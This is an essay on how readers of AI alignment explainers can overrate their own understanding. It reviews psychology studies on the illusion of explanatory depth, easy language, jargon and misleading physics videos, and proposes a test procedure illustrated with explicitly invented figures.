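# The illusion of understanding among readers of AI alignment explainers: how to detect it and what reduces it

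## What readers of alignment explainers can mistake for understanding

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers or users intend. Most people learn about it through explainers, which are articles, videos, book chapters and course readings that present technical ideas to non-specialists. A reader can finish an explainer able to repeat an idea and confident that they understand it, then fail to apply it to a case the explainer didn't cover. Psychologists use the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for the general mistake of believing you can explain how something works in more detail than you can. Experiments have found this illusion with everyday devices, but nobody seems to have tested readers of alignment explainers for it directly.

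Some explainers are popular books, such as Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020). Others are forum posts that explain research papers with simple examples, such as a brain searching for a way to get ice cream, or the Irish elk, whose antlers grew too large for its own good. Short courses put readings in order and add a discussion group. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) runs for eight weeks, with no work outside the weekly meetings. BlueDot, a training organisation, also uses its *Technical AI Safety* course for recruiting, scouting participants and introducing promising ones to hiring managers. Some people who learn from explainers are therefore close to doing the research themselves.

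Robert Miles's videos are the best known. In *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) gathered answers from about fifty people, all of whom thought of Miles first, and estimated that viewers had spent about 31.6 million minutes on his channel. They also tried to score how well each video conveys its message, and one of their examples was explaining instrumental convergence (defined below). The average Miles video counted as 1, and a video scored lower the more minutes of it a rater would trade for one minute of Miles. No viewer took a test. One creator objected to an overall quality score of 0.2, which also covered the audience and the choice of message, and gave the same channel 2.7. The creator had a stake in the answer, but the thirteenfold gap suggests that such scores are very imprecise.

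### The basic terms

Developers of a modern AI system choose a score rather than writing the system's behaviour line by line. A training procedure then adjusts the system's internal numbers, a little at a time, to improve the score. Many explainers divide what can go wrong into two problems. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a score that captures what the developers want. Inner alignment is the problem of training a system that pursues that score rather than something else that happened to correlate with it during training.

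| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Inner misalignment | A trained system pursues a goal that differs from the objective its developers trained it on; stricter and looser definitions exist |
| Mesa-optimizer | A trained model that itself searches for actions that score well on some objective of its own |
| Specification gaming | Scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not want, because the objective was wrong |
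| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations although the training feedback was correct |
| Instrumental convergence | The thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources |
| Inductive bias | A learning method's tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the training data equally well |
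| Frame | A way of describing a problem that picks out some features as the ones that matter; it can be useful without being an established result |
| Processing fluency | The felt ease of taking in a text, picture or talk |
| Easiness effect | The tendency of lay readers to find easy science texts more credible and to trust their own judgement of them more |
| Transfer | Applying an idea correctly to a case that nobody used to teach it |
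| Calibration | The match between how well people think they will do and how well they do |
| Worked problem | A problem with a full, reasoned solution for the learner to study |

### Four abilities, shown on a thermostat

Readers who say they understand an idea can mean at least four things: that they can repeat its definition, recognise a familiar example, apply it to a new case, or say whether it is a theorem, a finding, an argument or a guess. The example of a home thermostat shows how different these abilities are.

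A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and switches the furnace on and off to keep it near the setting. Most people could repeat that definition after hearing it once. It isn't much harder to recognise examples, such as the dial in the hall and perhaps the ones on the oven and in the refrigerator.

Suppose you come home to a cold house and want the air at 68°F as soon as possible. By the definition, turning the thermostat to 85 won't help, because the furnace is either on or off and runs at the same rate whatever the setting. The higher setting only keeps it running after the room has reached 68. The anthropologist Willett Kempton called this the feedback theory. Drawing on interviews with Michigan residents, his *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986) also describes a rival valve theory, in which the dial works like a tap and a higher setting sends out more heat per minute. Kempton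 cites a Welsh study of 38 houses in which 62% of residents said the full setting would warm a cold house faster. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would have turned the dial past the temperature they wanted, depending on which questions about similar situations they had answered beforehand.

Even the right definition can lead to a wrong answer. One woman told Kempton about a husband who knew that the furnace "kicks in now and then" to hold the temperature. The husband concluded that turning the heat down at night saves no fuel, since the furnace has to warm the whole house up again in the morning. What the husband lacked was a second idea, that a house leaks heat faster the warmer it is inside. With that added, the answer takes one line:

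heat supplied = k ∫ (T_in − T_out) dt + C (T_end − T_start)

Here k is how leaky the house is, and C is how much heat its walls and furniture store per degree. If the house starts the night at 65°F and later returns to that temperature, the last term is zero. That leaves only the heat lost through leaks, and the house loses less during every hour it is colder. So turning the heat down saves fuel, at least if the furnace's efficiency is constant.

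Readers can also miss what kind of claim each of these is, and the thermostat examples include four kinds. The night-time saving is a small theorem that follows from the assumption about leaking heat and is only as good as that assumption. The Welsh 62% is a finding about 38 houses. The third is an interpretation. Kempton had automatic records from a New Jersey family that changed its thermostat at least hourly while anyone was awake, and argued that they held the valve theory, but never interviewed them and conceded in a footnote that they might have been disagreeing about the temperature. The fourth, that most people hold some mixture of the two theories, is a guess, which Kempton called a "sense" and offered without formal data. A reader who remembers only that "people don't understand thermostats" has lost these differences and probably won't notice.

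### Passwords

Readers can mistake knowing the right words for understanding. The best-known account of this mistake among people who read about alignment is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Guessing the Teacher's Password* (2007), which forum posts were still citing in 2026. Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had learned from popular physics books by the age of nine that light, sound and matter were waves. Years later, Yudkowsky read the *Feynman Lectures on Physics* and could follow the derivation of the wave equation, but thought about it on and off for three days before its truth seemed obvious. Only then did Yudkowsky realise that the nine-year-old had had no idea what a physicist means by "wave". The child had used the same words as a physicist but could not use them to predict anything.

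The essay's main example is a classroom one. A metal plate stands next to a radiator, and its far side feels warmer than its near side. The teacher asks why. A student who has heard the phrases "heat conduction", "heat convection" and "radiant heat" that term picks one and offers it with a question mark. Yet conduction from the radiator should make the near side warmer, so the phrase doesn't explain the observation; it clashes with it. The student never finds this out, because the student is trying to produce the phrase that the teacher wants, which Yudkowsky calls the password. (In another essay Yudkowsky gives the solution: the teacher had turned the plate around before the class came in.)

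Yudkowsky's test for a real belief is whether it controls what a person expects to observe. Someone who measures the plate at a few points and uses the diffusion equation to predict the next reading passes. So does someone who has no equation but pictures something flowing and holds a match near the cooler side to see where the heat goes. Most explainers leave out the mathematics, but their readers can still form a real belief if it leads them to expect something that could turn out wrong.

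Commenters on the essay reasonably replied that people learn a language by copying what others say, and that a child who repeats a new word before understanding it is doing nothing wrong. A teacher may need pupils to remember "light is waves" for a while so that they have something to attach later ideas to. One commenter who teaches photosynthesis to children starts with a bare definition because leaf anatomy is in the next year's textbook. Another pointed out that students can't know in advance when the words are enough, so if words alone earn the marks, the curriculum is at fault.

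Yudkowsky agrees that "heat conduction?" can be a first step, as long as the student doesn't think the phrase is what they were looking for. The two sides disagree about how often learners take the second step when nobody makes them, and Yudkowsky supports his view with a childhood memory and a broad claim about human history, not data. The photosynthesis pupils have another year of school in which to learn more, but someone who has watched a twenty-minute video on mesa-optimizers often has no next lesson, and may have nobody to tell them that the word was only the beginning.

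### Taking a model for the truth

A learner can also use an idea competently but mistake a model for established fact. *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*, a forum post by Akash (2022) with Thomas Larsen, describes newcomers who hear that there is "inner alignment and outer alignment", and perhaps that inner alignment matters most, and set about solving them. They don't realise that this is one way of dividing up the problem. "This is not the truth. This is a model," Akash and Larsen wrote. The post also describes newcomers who assume they are stupid when they can't follow a text, though the text may be unclear or wrong, and some who join a senior researcher's project without understanding how it would help with alignment as a whole.

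A course could encourage the error of treating inner and outer alignment as separate parts of the problem. The MIT AI Alignment syllabus sensibly gives each its own unit. It lists reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the signal that scores it, under inner alignment, but the topic would fit about as well beside specification gaming in the outer alignment unit. A newcomer who thinks the two are separate has no reason to expect cases that could belong to either.

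A commenter on the traps post argued that a complete solution to inner alignment would make the remaining problems far easier, if not trivial. The obvious objection is that a system that faithfully pursues a badly chosen score still does the wrong thing. The commenter may have had an answer to this, or may have taken the division between inner alignment and the other problems on trust. Nobody can tell which from one sentence, and this makes it hard to judge understanding by what people write.

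Others who work with newcomers report much the same. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* (2023) describes reading-group members who skim the texts and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments, and organisers who present instrumental convergence as inevitable. Its suggestions include reading during the meetings. *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* is by a researcher who had talked one to one with roughly 75 fellows on AI safety and governance programmes. The researcher judged that a large fraction of fellows could not rebuild the case for AI risk from scratch, and admitted to having the same problem. Most of the 75 worked on governance, so the judgement is less reliable for technical researchers.

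The nearest thing to a count comes from the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, quoted in *A basic argument for AI risk* (Sempere, 2022). Shah asked people to make a case for working on alignment that Shah would not find clearly flawed. Shah first remembered one success in about twenty attempts, then checked and counted two in at least nineteen. The rate is low, but Shah was the only judge, and the quotation leaves out how Shah chose the people.

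All of this is testimony from practitioners rather than measurement. Their agreement carries some weight because they have long experience with newcomers, but it would carry more if their views were independent. They read the same forums and sometimes each other. For example, the outreach post cites Shah's remark as support.

### What would count as evidence of the illusion

A wrong answer alone doesn't show an illusion of understanding, because people can be wrong and still know that they don't understand. In Kempton's interviews, the fullest version of the valve theory came from Bill, a well-educated man who had predictions, habits that matched them and a list of similar devices, from electric mixers to taps. He was wrong about the mechanism, but he also said, "I really am ignorant about the functioning of these devices," and thought that any account he gave would be speculation. If anything,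 he underrated how complete his theory was.

Detecting the illusion therefore requires measuring both what a reader claims to be able to do and what the same reader then does. Before a test, readers might predict how many of five unfamiliar cases they will judge correctly and say how sure they are of their reasons. If most predict four and get two, that is evidence of the illusion, but if as many guess too low as too high, they are just poor at predicting their scores. The claim and the test also have to concern the same ability, because failing on a new case wouldn't refute a reader who said only "I know what the word means now." To attribute the illusion to the explainer, one would also need to know how the same readers, or similar ones, rated themselves and performed without it.

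The test questions also need checking. The Massachusetts students' answers shifted with whatever they had been thinking about just before, and even the thermostat question has more than one defensible answer. Kempton notes that someone who comes in from the cold may feel comfortable sooner with the dial set high, because clothes, walls and furniture are still cold when the air reaches the right temperature. A reader who says "turn it up" for that reason understands more than the answer key covers, so the test has to collect reasons along with answers.

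Shah's count can't show an illusion of understanding on its own, because it doesn't record how well the nineteen expected to do. The account of the 75 fellows has a different problem. Its author thinks the most confused fellows are the least likely to admit it, because admitting it feels like saying they don't belong on the programme. A fellow who knows they are confused and hides it has no illusion of understanding, but looks the same to an observer as a fellow who has one. Only a private rating, with no job or place on a programme depending on it, could separate the two.

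## Why a clear explanation leaves readers too confident

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil gave the illusion of explanatory depth its name in 2002. They asked people how well they understood 48 everyday things, such as zippers and can openers, then had them explain a few. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, and Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, both ran versions of the procedure and describe its steps:

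1. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow and deep understanding. A 7 meant a perfectly detailed mental blueprint and a 1 little more than a vague image, as Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?* describes the two ends.
2. They rated their understanding of all 48 items.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items and rated those four again.
4. They answered a question about each that nobody could get right without knowing the mechanism, and gave another rating. One of Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's questions was how pulling the handle of an air pump gets air into the chamber.
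5. They read an expert's explanation and, in the light of it, rated what they had known before reading.
6. They rated what they understood now.

People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain. Gaviria and Corredor report that Johnson and colleagues later used two of the original studies to calculate the drop, which was 0.49 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an average later rating would have been at about the 31st percentile in the first round. This moderate drop measures a change in people's opinion of themselves, not the quality of their explanations. Part of it may be statistical, because unusually high ratings tend to come down when people are asked again. When Rozenblit and Keil told people in advance that they would be tested, the drop shrank, but "the illusion held", in a passage that the blog Skeptophilia quotes.

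The drop was much smaller for facts, such as national capitals, and for the plots of films, and there was no drop for procedures such as cooking pasta. One likely reason is that people can check these kinds of knowledge on the spot. If someone asks whether you know the capital of Australia, you can find out by trying to recall the name. A cook has made pasta many times and remembers the steps. But few people have ever had to explain how a zipper works, and it isn't obvious where the explanation should stop. Saying that the slider pushes the teeth together doesn't explain why they stay together or what separates them when the slider moves the other way.

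The usual theory is that people mistake a rough sense of what sort of causes are at work for the ability to explain those causes in detail. In Gaviria and Corredor's example, people who know which natural disasters go with climate change assume they also know how greenhouse gases interact with infrared light. But Fisher and Keil found that university graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics like wifi. The theory doesn't easily explain this, since a rough sense of causes ought to mislead them about wifi too. Gaviria and Corredor suspected that people rate themselves partly by what they think they should know. Their earlier studies supported the idea, but in the 2024 experiment, where 255 students rated their understanding of events in their country's history, the desirability of the knowledge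 had no direct effect.

### Knowing what a thing does

Another account is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. Someone who uses a ballpoint pen every day reads "how well do you understand how a pen works?" and rates how well they know what it does. They notice the difference only when they have to write out how the ball and the ink work.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this on 83 students. Some rated their general understanding of a list of devices, as in the original procedure, and others rated how deeply they understood the physical and mechanical workings. All then explained a zipper and a hand-operated air pump. The drop in rated understanding was 0.60 standard deviations smaller in the group that had rated the workings. In that group, the drop disappeared for the air pump and was smaller for the zipper. The combined analysis seems to treat each student's two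 ratings as independent, which makes the result look more precise than it is, but the difference also appears when each device is analyzed separately.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) gives a good reason to think the illusion is more than a misunderstanding between experimenter and participant, even if the wording of the first question caused the whole drop in ratings. In the standard procedure, people see a detailed mechanical explanation while they learn the rating scale, so they ought to know which kind of understanding the question is about. If they still rate their grasp of the function, they have misjudged their own understanding.

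Zemla and Corral showed 329 students pictures of 41 devices and asked how well they understood how each one works. Half saw whole objects and half saw the same devices with their parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for whole objects and 4.22 for exposed parts. Ratings were higher for the whole object for every device except a spray bottle, where the two were almost equal. The students didn't have to explain how anything worked, so the experiment can't show which rating was more accurate, and exposed parts may simply make a device look daunting. In a second experiment, without pictures, people who first answered true-or-false questions about mechanisms rated their understanding lower than people who answered questions about functions, although neither group was told how well they had done.

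The main evidence against the account is that Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for natural phenomena such as tides and earthquakes, which have no function that anyone could mistake for a mechanism. The illusion was somewhat larger for devices, but the difference was just short of statistical significance, and they concluded that confusing function with mechanism was a small factor. A similar confusion does seem to occur with political policies, however. In a study that Zemla and Corral describe, people rated their understanding of a policy lower after explaining how it would work, but not after listing reasons for it. Knowing what something is for may well explain some of people's overconfidence, but not all of it.

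*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that after trying to explain how a zipper works, people also reported knowing less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Neither account predicts this. Finding a gap in your knowledge of zippers isn't evidence of a gap in your knowledge of snow, so at least part of the drop must be a general loss of confidence. That could still be an improvement for someone who overrates their understanding of everything. But a reader whose confidence in one idea falls after an exercise hasn't necessarily learned anything about how well they understand that idea.

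### Ease as a signal

People overrate how well they understand things they already believe they know, such as how zippers work or what causes tides. The experience of following an explainer can also raise readers' confidence.

People judge how much they know about something from cues, not by searching their whole memory. One of the strongest cues is processing fluency, or how easy something feels to process. This feeling carries some information because, as Gaviria and Corredor note, people tend to remember less of what they found hard to process. It misleads when the ease comes from something other than knowledge.

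Zemla and Corral describe an experiment in which people who had watched a video of a pilot landing a plane were more confident that they could land one safely than people who hadn't, though a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". In another, people thought they understood facts about the brain better when the text came with brain images than when it came with a bar graph showing the same information. In a Harvard experiment, physics students felt they had learned more from a polished lecture than from a class of active exercises, though they had learned less from the lecture.

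Other people's knowledge can have a similar effect. People rate their own understanding of a phenomenon higher after hearing that scientists understand it or when they have access to the internet, even if nobody has explained the phenomenon to them.

### Plain language and the easiness effect

Lay readers also become more willing to judge a scientific claim when the text about it is easy, which is called the easiness effect. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes the basic experiment. Non-experts read arguments for medical claims, written either with many technical terms or with familiar words in their place. Readers of the easy versions agreed more with the claims, trusted their own judgement more and felt less need to ask an expert, even though the underlying medical question was just as hard. Judging an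 argument takes more than following it, because the reader also needs to know what the writer left out.

The effect has two possible explanations. Readers may conclude from an easy text that the subject itself is simple and that they are therefore competent to judge it. Alternatively, ease of reading may directly make the content feel familiar and so more likely to be true. These explanations are hard to separate because a text that makes a subject look simple is usually easy to read as well.

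Most of this research used written texts. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar, 2025) used animated video, which is closer to how many people now come across science. The participants were 179 non-psychology students at German-language universities. Each watched four animations of about two minutes, each summarising a real study in social or political psychology. One group heard plain-language summaries, and the other heard the scientific abstracts of the same studies, with statistical terms and more complex pictures. The plain-language group rated the videos as more comprehensible, at 5.68 against 5.13 on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the three ratings that made up the easiness effect. Partial eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that is associated with the type of video.

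| Statement | Plain-language video | Scientific video | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| This summary is trustworthy | 5.16 | 4.56 | 0.072 |
| I can evaluate whether the study is true | 3.52 | 3.11 | 0.028 |
| I can decide without further information | 3.14 | 2.92 | 0.010 (not significant) |

The effect on trust is medium and the effect on confidence is small. The plain-language group doubted its own abilities less than the other group did, but its ratings were still below the middle of the scale on both statements about those abilities. Nobody tested how well the viewers could evaluate a study, so the experiment can't show that they were overconfident. Both groups were about equally inclined to look up the full paper or watch another video on the topic.

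Before reading the summaries, about two fifths of the participants saw a 4.5-minute animation about the easiness effect, its causes and dangers, and ways to counter it. The animation made no significant difference to anything measured. Average trust was 4.75 among those who had seen it and 4.90 among those who hadn't, and confidence in evaluating the studies was 3.26 against 3.33. This doesn't rule out an effect on trust. Based on the published averages and spreads, the effect could plausibly be anywhere from a rise of about 0.2 points to a fall of about 0.5, which would be nearly as large as the gap between the two kinds of summary. Salzmann and colleagues point out that the videos that have reduced other biases ran for half an hour or more and often included everyday scenarios or exercises. The format may also matter, since the animation warned about easy material but was itself easy to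 follow.

In earlier attempts to reduce the effect, telling readers that a claim was controversial, or that the topic was more complex than it looked, weakened it without removing it. Presenting the text as coming from an obviously unreliable source didn't remove it either.

An experiment by Scharrer and colleagues suggests that clear writing inflates confidence most among readers who already agree with the writer. They chose 43 students who firmly believed that humans are causing climate change and gave each of them four short texts. Two supported that belief and two blamed natural causes, and one of each pair was easy to read. Ease of reading changed the students' judgements only when the text agreed with them. A text that contradicted them seems to have reminded them how little they knew, even when it was easy to read. With 43 students, though, the experiment could have missed a smaller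 effect for the texts that contradicted them.

Some studies have found the reverse of the easiness effect: people gave more credence to texts with references, details of method and formal phrasing. This is called the scientificness effect. One study compared the two effects directly and found that scientific features raised credibility while easy language did not. Another found that easy language could make up for missing scientific features, especially when the topic wasn't very complex. Salzmann and colleagues suggest that their cartoon format hid the scientific features that would otherwise have impressed people. In both sets of results, lay readers use the style of a text to judge its content, so neither gives writers a reason to make their texts harder. A writer who combines plain words with a long list of references might benefit from both effects.

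### A wrong video that felt as clear as a right one

The easiness experiments don't show how much people learned. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (2022) tested knowledge as well as confidence. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had noticed that popular videos sometimes present well-known misconceptions as correct physics. A video on a German YouTube channel introduced force by saying that a powerful person "has got a lot of force", and so has a car, as if a body could store force. By June 2021 the video had nearly 600,000 views, and one viewer had commented that it was much better than what their teacher did.

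Kulgemeyer and Wittwer made two videos of a little over two minutes, with the same speaker and visuals. In the correct one, force makes an object accelerate, and friction slows a golf ball after someone hits it. In the incorrect one, an object needs force to move at all, heavy and fast objects have a lot of it, and the golf ball stops when its stored force runs out. Both ended with a prompt to explain why a bicycle speeds up downhill. The viewers were 149 first-year students training to be primary school teachers, most of whom had taken no physics in their last three years of school.

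Afterwards the two groups were equally convinced that they had seen a good explanation and understood it. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 is the strongest belief, the misled group averaged 1.66 and the other 1.71. Their knowledge was very different:

| Score from 0 to 1 | Misconception video, before | Misconception video, after | Correct video, before | Correct video, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
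| Correct ideas about force | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Misconceptions about force | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The misconceptions did not feel more convincing than the truth, although Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected them to because they fit everyday experience (a bicycle does stop when you stop pedalling). The students' sense of having understood did not indicate which video they had seen. The scale mixes several beliefs, including whether the video was scientifically correct and whether its examples were good, and nobody filled it in beforehand, so the experiment can't show how much either video raised confidence. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer apply "illusion" only to the misled group, but a score of 0.63 on questions written to match the video suggests that some viewers of the correct one understood less than they thought.

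### When technical terms help and when they hurt

In nine experiments with 6,698 people, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, found that whether technical terms lower readers' confidence depends on how good the explanation is without them. One topic was why some sweets give off sparks of light when crushed. A circular explanation, which only restates the thing it should explain, read "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". A second version added that charged leptons collide and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. A third replaced the plain words with the technical terms, without making the explanation longer. Other participants read minimal explanations, or complete ones that covered every step from crushing the sugar to static electricity to the release of light.

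The table shows how ratings changed, in points on the rating scale, compared with ratings of the same explanation in plain words. An asterisk marks changes too small to distinguish from zero.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, terms added | Satisfaction, terms replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, terms added | Comprehensibility, terms replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10* | −0.48 |
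| Minimal | −0.02* | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08* | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they had almost no content. Cruz and Lombrozo argue that lay readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar term fills it. Participants rated circular explanations as having fewer gaps when they included jargon, and this accounted for part or all of the rise in satisfaction, depending on the experiment. Jargon still had this effect when "hydrolysis" was replaced with the invented word "dryholysis", so readers can't have been getting much from the meaning of the words.

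Having to explain undid much of this. In one experiment, 512 people read two circular explanations, one with jargon and one without, and then wrote their own. Their ratings of how well they could explain the phenomenon fell by 0.42 points where they had read jargon and rose by 0.17 where they hadn't. In a subsample that Cruz and Lombrozo examined, only 22% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any. The rest of these writers had been relying on words they couldn't reproduce. People's ratings tracked how good others would find their explanations only after they had written them, and the improvement was small. Relying on jargon in this way resembles Yudkowsky's complaint about the student who offers "heat conduction?" as a password, except that these readers got the password from the explanation.

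People underestimated the quality of their own explanations in every condition, although Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that those who read jargon would overestimate it. The raters were also lay people, and they gave higher marks to explanations that kept the jargon, so their ratings are a poor measure of accuracy. The experiments still show that jargon makes people worse at telling their good explanations from their poor ones, but they don't show that people overestimate their explanations overall.

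Jargon can also usefully remind readers that they haven't studied a subject. They may sensibly take an unfamiliar term as a sign that somebody else understands the matter, and technical wording did make people more inclined to defer to experts. Plain wording tends to make them less inclined to defer. Removing every technical term from a difficult subject makes it easier to follow, but may also remove that reminder.

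### Explanations from chatbots

*Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint, reports an experiment in which 102 university students predicted how well they could answer four questions, wrote explanations and then rated them. One group first put the questions to a custom version of ChatGPT, whose answers the researchers had fixed in advance. A second group received the same texts directly, and a third received nothing. The chatbot group had the largest gap between predictions and later self-ratings, and its explanations were less accurate than those of the group that received the texts directly.

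Since the words were the same, the difference must come from how the students got them. Perhaps an answer that arrives on request feels more like one's own knowledge, or perhaps the students read it less carefully. Both explanations fit the results, and the groups were small, with about 34 students each. The answers were also fixed, so the experiment didn't test what only a chatbot can do, such as asking the reader to try an explanation first. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) favours the first explanation. It suggests that people think they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that the illusion will grow as access gets easier. This fits the finding about internet access, but the growth is still only a prediction.

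### How much of this carries over to alignment explainers

None of these experiments used an alignment explainer, so applying them to one is inference, and some steps of it are safer than others.

Alignment explainers are largely about mechanisms, the kind of knowledge that people overrate most. An account of inner misalignment, for example, has to say how training on one objective could produce a system with a different goal. A reader can learn that the term refers to an AI with the wrong goal without following how training would lead there, and may then rate their understanding by the part they know. People also overrate how well they understand zippers, but the comparison isn't exact, because they have used zippers for years. Few newcomers have heard of inner misalignment before, so whatever confidence they have in their understanding of it probably comes from the explainer itself.

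Many popular explainers also use plain words, friendly narration and drawings, like Salzmann and colleagues' easy videos. They probably raise trust and confidence in a similar way, though a twenty-minute video has more time for difficult material than a two-minute summary. If the climate result also holds for AI, the effect will be larger for viewers who already worry about AI than for sceptics. An organiser of a reading group on AI risk should therefore expect the most confident members to include people who already agreed with the readings before starting them.

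How far the jargon findings apply depends on whether an explainer gives a cause or only a term. For example, an explainer might describe a robot that learned to head for the wrong place because its goal "misgeneralized". That term is only a name for this kind of failure, so the sentence repeats what happened without giving a cause. A reader may still feel that the term explains the failure. An explainer that describes what the robot saw in training, and which rules would have earned the same score there, doesn't rely on the term to seem like an explanation.

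The results from the physics videos apply less directly to alignment explainers, because an explainer may contain no mistakes and because physicists agree about force more than alignment researchers agree about inner misalignment. But they show that viewers' satisfaction is poor evidence of what they have learned. Abramovitch and Chen collected ratings of how well each AI safety video conveys its message, and those ratings are poor evidence of learning too.

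Some newcomers have too little confidence instead, like those in Akash and Larsen's post who blame themselves when they can't understand a text. A dense forum post full of unexplained terms is more likely to cause this than overconfidence. The experiments suggest that the illusion is most likely in someone who watches a polished video alone, agrees with it, and never has to explain it to anyone.

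## Measuring whether a reader understands as much as they think

Readers can't identify what they are currently failing to notice by introspection, because identifying it would mean they had noticed it. They may only later recognise a gap, such as how little they knew about inner misalignment a year ago. Smithson (2026), in *Combatting Meta-Ignorance in Science Through Dialogs with Diverse Experts*, concludes that only other people can detect such unnoticed gaps, and probably not people who share the reader's views and training. Someone who watches videos alone can get some of that outside view from a test written by someone else.

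### A procedure

Assign readers at random to one of two explainers that make the same claims, one easy and one denser. They read it, put it away and then do the following:

1. They rate from 1 to 7 how well they could explain one particular mechanism, such as how training can produce a system with the wrong goal. After seeing a sample question, they also predict how many of ten new cases they will judge correctly. This separates illusion from ignorance that readers admit to, and the sample stops them from predicting their score on a quiz about definitions instead.
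2. They write out the explanation step by step. Markers who don't know which text each reader had check it against a list of causal steps. This catches readers who recognise the right words but can't connect them.
3. They rate themselves and predict their score again. A fall suggests that the first answers came partly from never having tried to explain the idea.
4. They judge the ten new cases, choosing among four options and giving a reason each time. Neither text contains any of the cases, so remembering its examples isn't enough. In some of them the idea doesn't apply, which catches readers who see inner misalignment everywhere.
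5. They sort claims from the text into theorems, experimental findings, arguments and guesses, after predicting their score on this too. This catches readers who take a model for the truth.
6. They define the main terms. This shows whether a reader who failed the new cases had at least taken in the text. It comes last because an easy success at the start could raise the predictions.

Readers have to write down their predictions before the test, because a reader who scores 5 can easily feel afterwards that 5 was about what they expected. Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study, recording their hypotheses before they see the data. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends preregistration to guard against hindsight and against ignoring failed explanations.

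A reader's reasons matter because a right answer can come with a wrong explanation. In the 1690s, Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was the most likely. But according to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, by Richard Shiffrin, Stephen Stigler and Frank Keil, his verbal explanation would have led to wrong answers on slightly different versions of the problem. A multiple-choice test would have missed this flaw because it records only the answer.

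The comparison with a denser text matters because people may overestimate their scores on any unfamiliar test, or may have arrived overconfident. Random assignment spreads both problems evenly across the two groups. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), an experiment on teaching AI literacy, shows how misleading the results from a single group can be. People who used interactive simulations improved on a test and rated their own understanding higher, but the control groups learned something too, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. A third group that reads nothing about alignment would also help, by showing how many of the new cases people can judge by common sense.

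### An invented example

Suppose readers of the easy text recall 9 of 10 definitions, and the two groups do as follows on the new cases. All the numbers are invented.

| Average out of 10 | Easy text | Dense text |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Actual score | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Gap | 3.0 | 0.7 |

The easy text raised readers' confidence much more than their understanding. Its readers predicted 2.5 more correct answers than the other group did, but gave only 0.2 more.

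The scores are also less impressive than they look, because guessing among four options gives 2.5 out of 10 on average. If a reader knows k of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected score s is

s = k + (10 − k)/4, so k = (4s − 10)/3

A score of 5 then means knowing about 3.3 of the ten cases, and a score of 4.8 means knowing about 3.1. If readers allowed for lucky guesses when they predicted their scores, the same formula converts their predictions to 7.3 and 4.0. The easy text's readers therefore knew about a third of the cases but thought they knew nearly three quarters.

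The strength of these conclusions depends on the number of readers. With 100 readers in each group and scores that typically vary by 2 points from reader to reader, the margin of error on the 0.2-point difference in scores is about 0.55 points either way, so the easy text might have taught nothing extra. The difference between the gaps is 2.3 points. If gaps typically vary by 2.5 points, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.7 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

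The dense text's readers may not be any better at judging their own understanding, though. Perhaps the hard prose made them all pessimistic, and their low predictions happened to match their scores on a hard test. On an easier test where they scored 8, the same predictions would have been 2.5 too low. One check is whether the readers who predicted higher scores also scored higher. Hosseini (2026), in *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes*, made a similar comparison among 13 students in a database course, who rated their own AI literacy and answered five questions about generative AI. The correlation was −0.39, so students who rated themselves higher tended to score lower, but with a class this small the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.2. Hosseini suggests that the students may have overestimated their abilities, but a correlation can't show that, because it would be the same if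 every student had rated themselves one point lower. Measuring overestimation requires comparing each prediction with the actual score, in the same units.

### When ratings fall by themselves

Part of any fall in ratings could be regression to the mean. When two measurements of the same people are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. Haaf, Cruz and Giacobello (2026), in *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding*, give an example with heights. Parents and their adult children both average 68.2 inches, with standard deviations of 2 inches for parents and 2.8 for children, and the correlation is 0.5. The slope of the prediction line is therefore 0.5 × 2.8/2 = 0.7, so a parent of 70.2 inches is predicted to have a child of 68.2 + 0.7 × 2 = 69.6 inches. The parent is one standard deviation above average, but the child's predicted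 height is only half a standard deviation above average.

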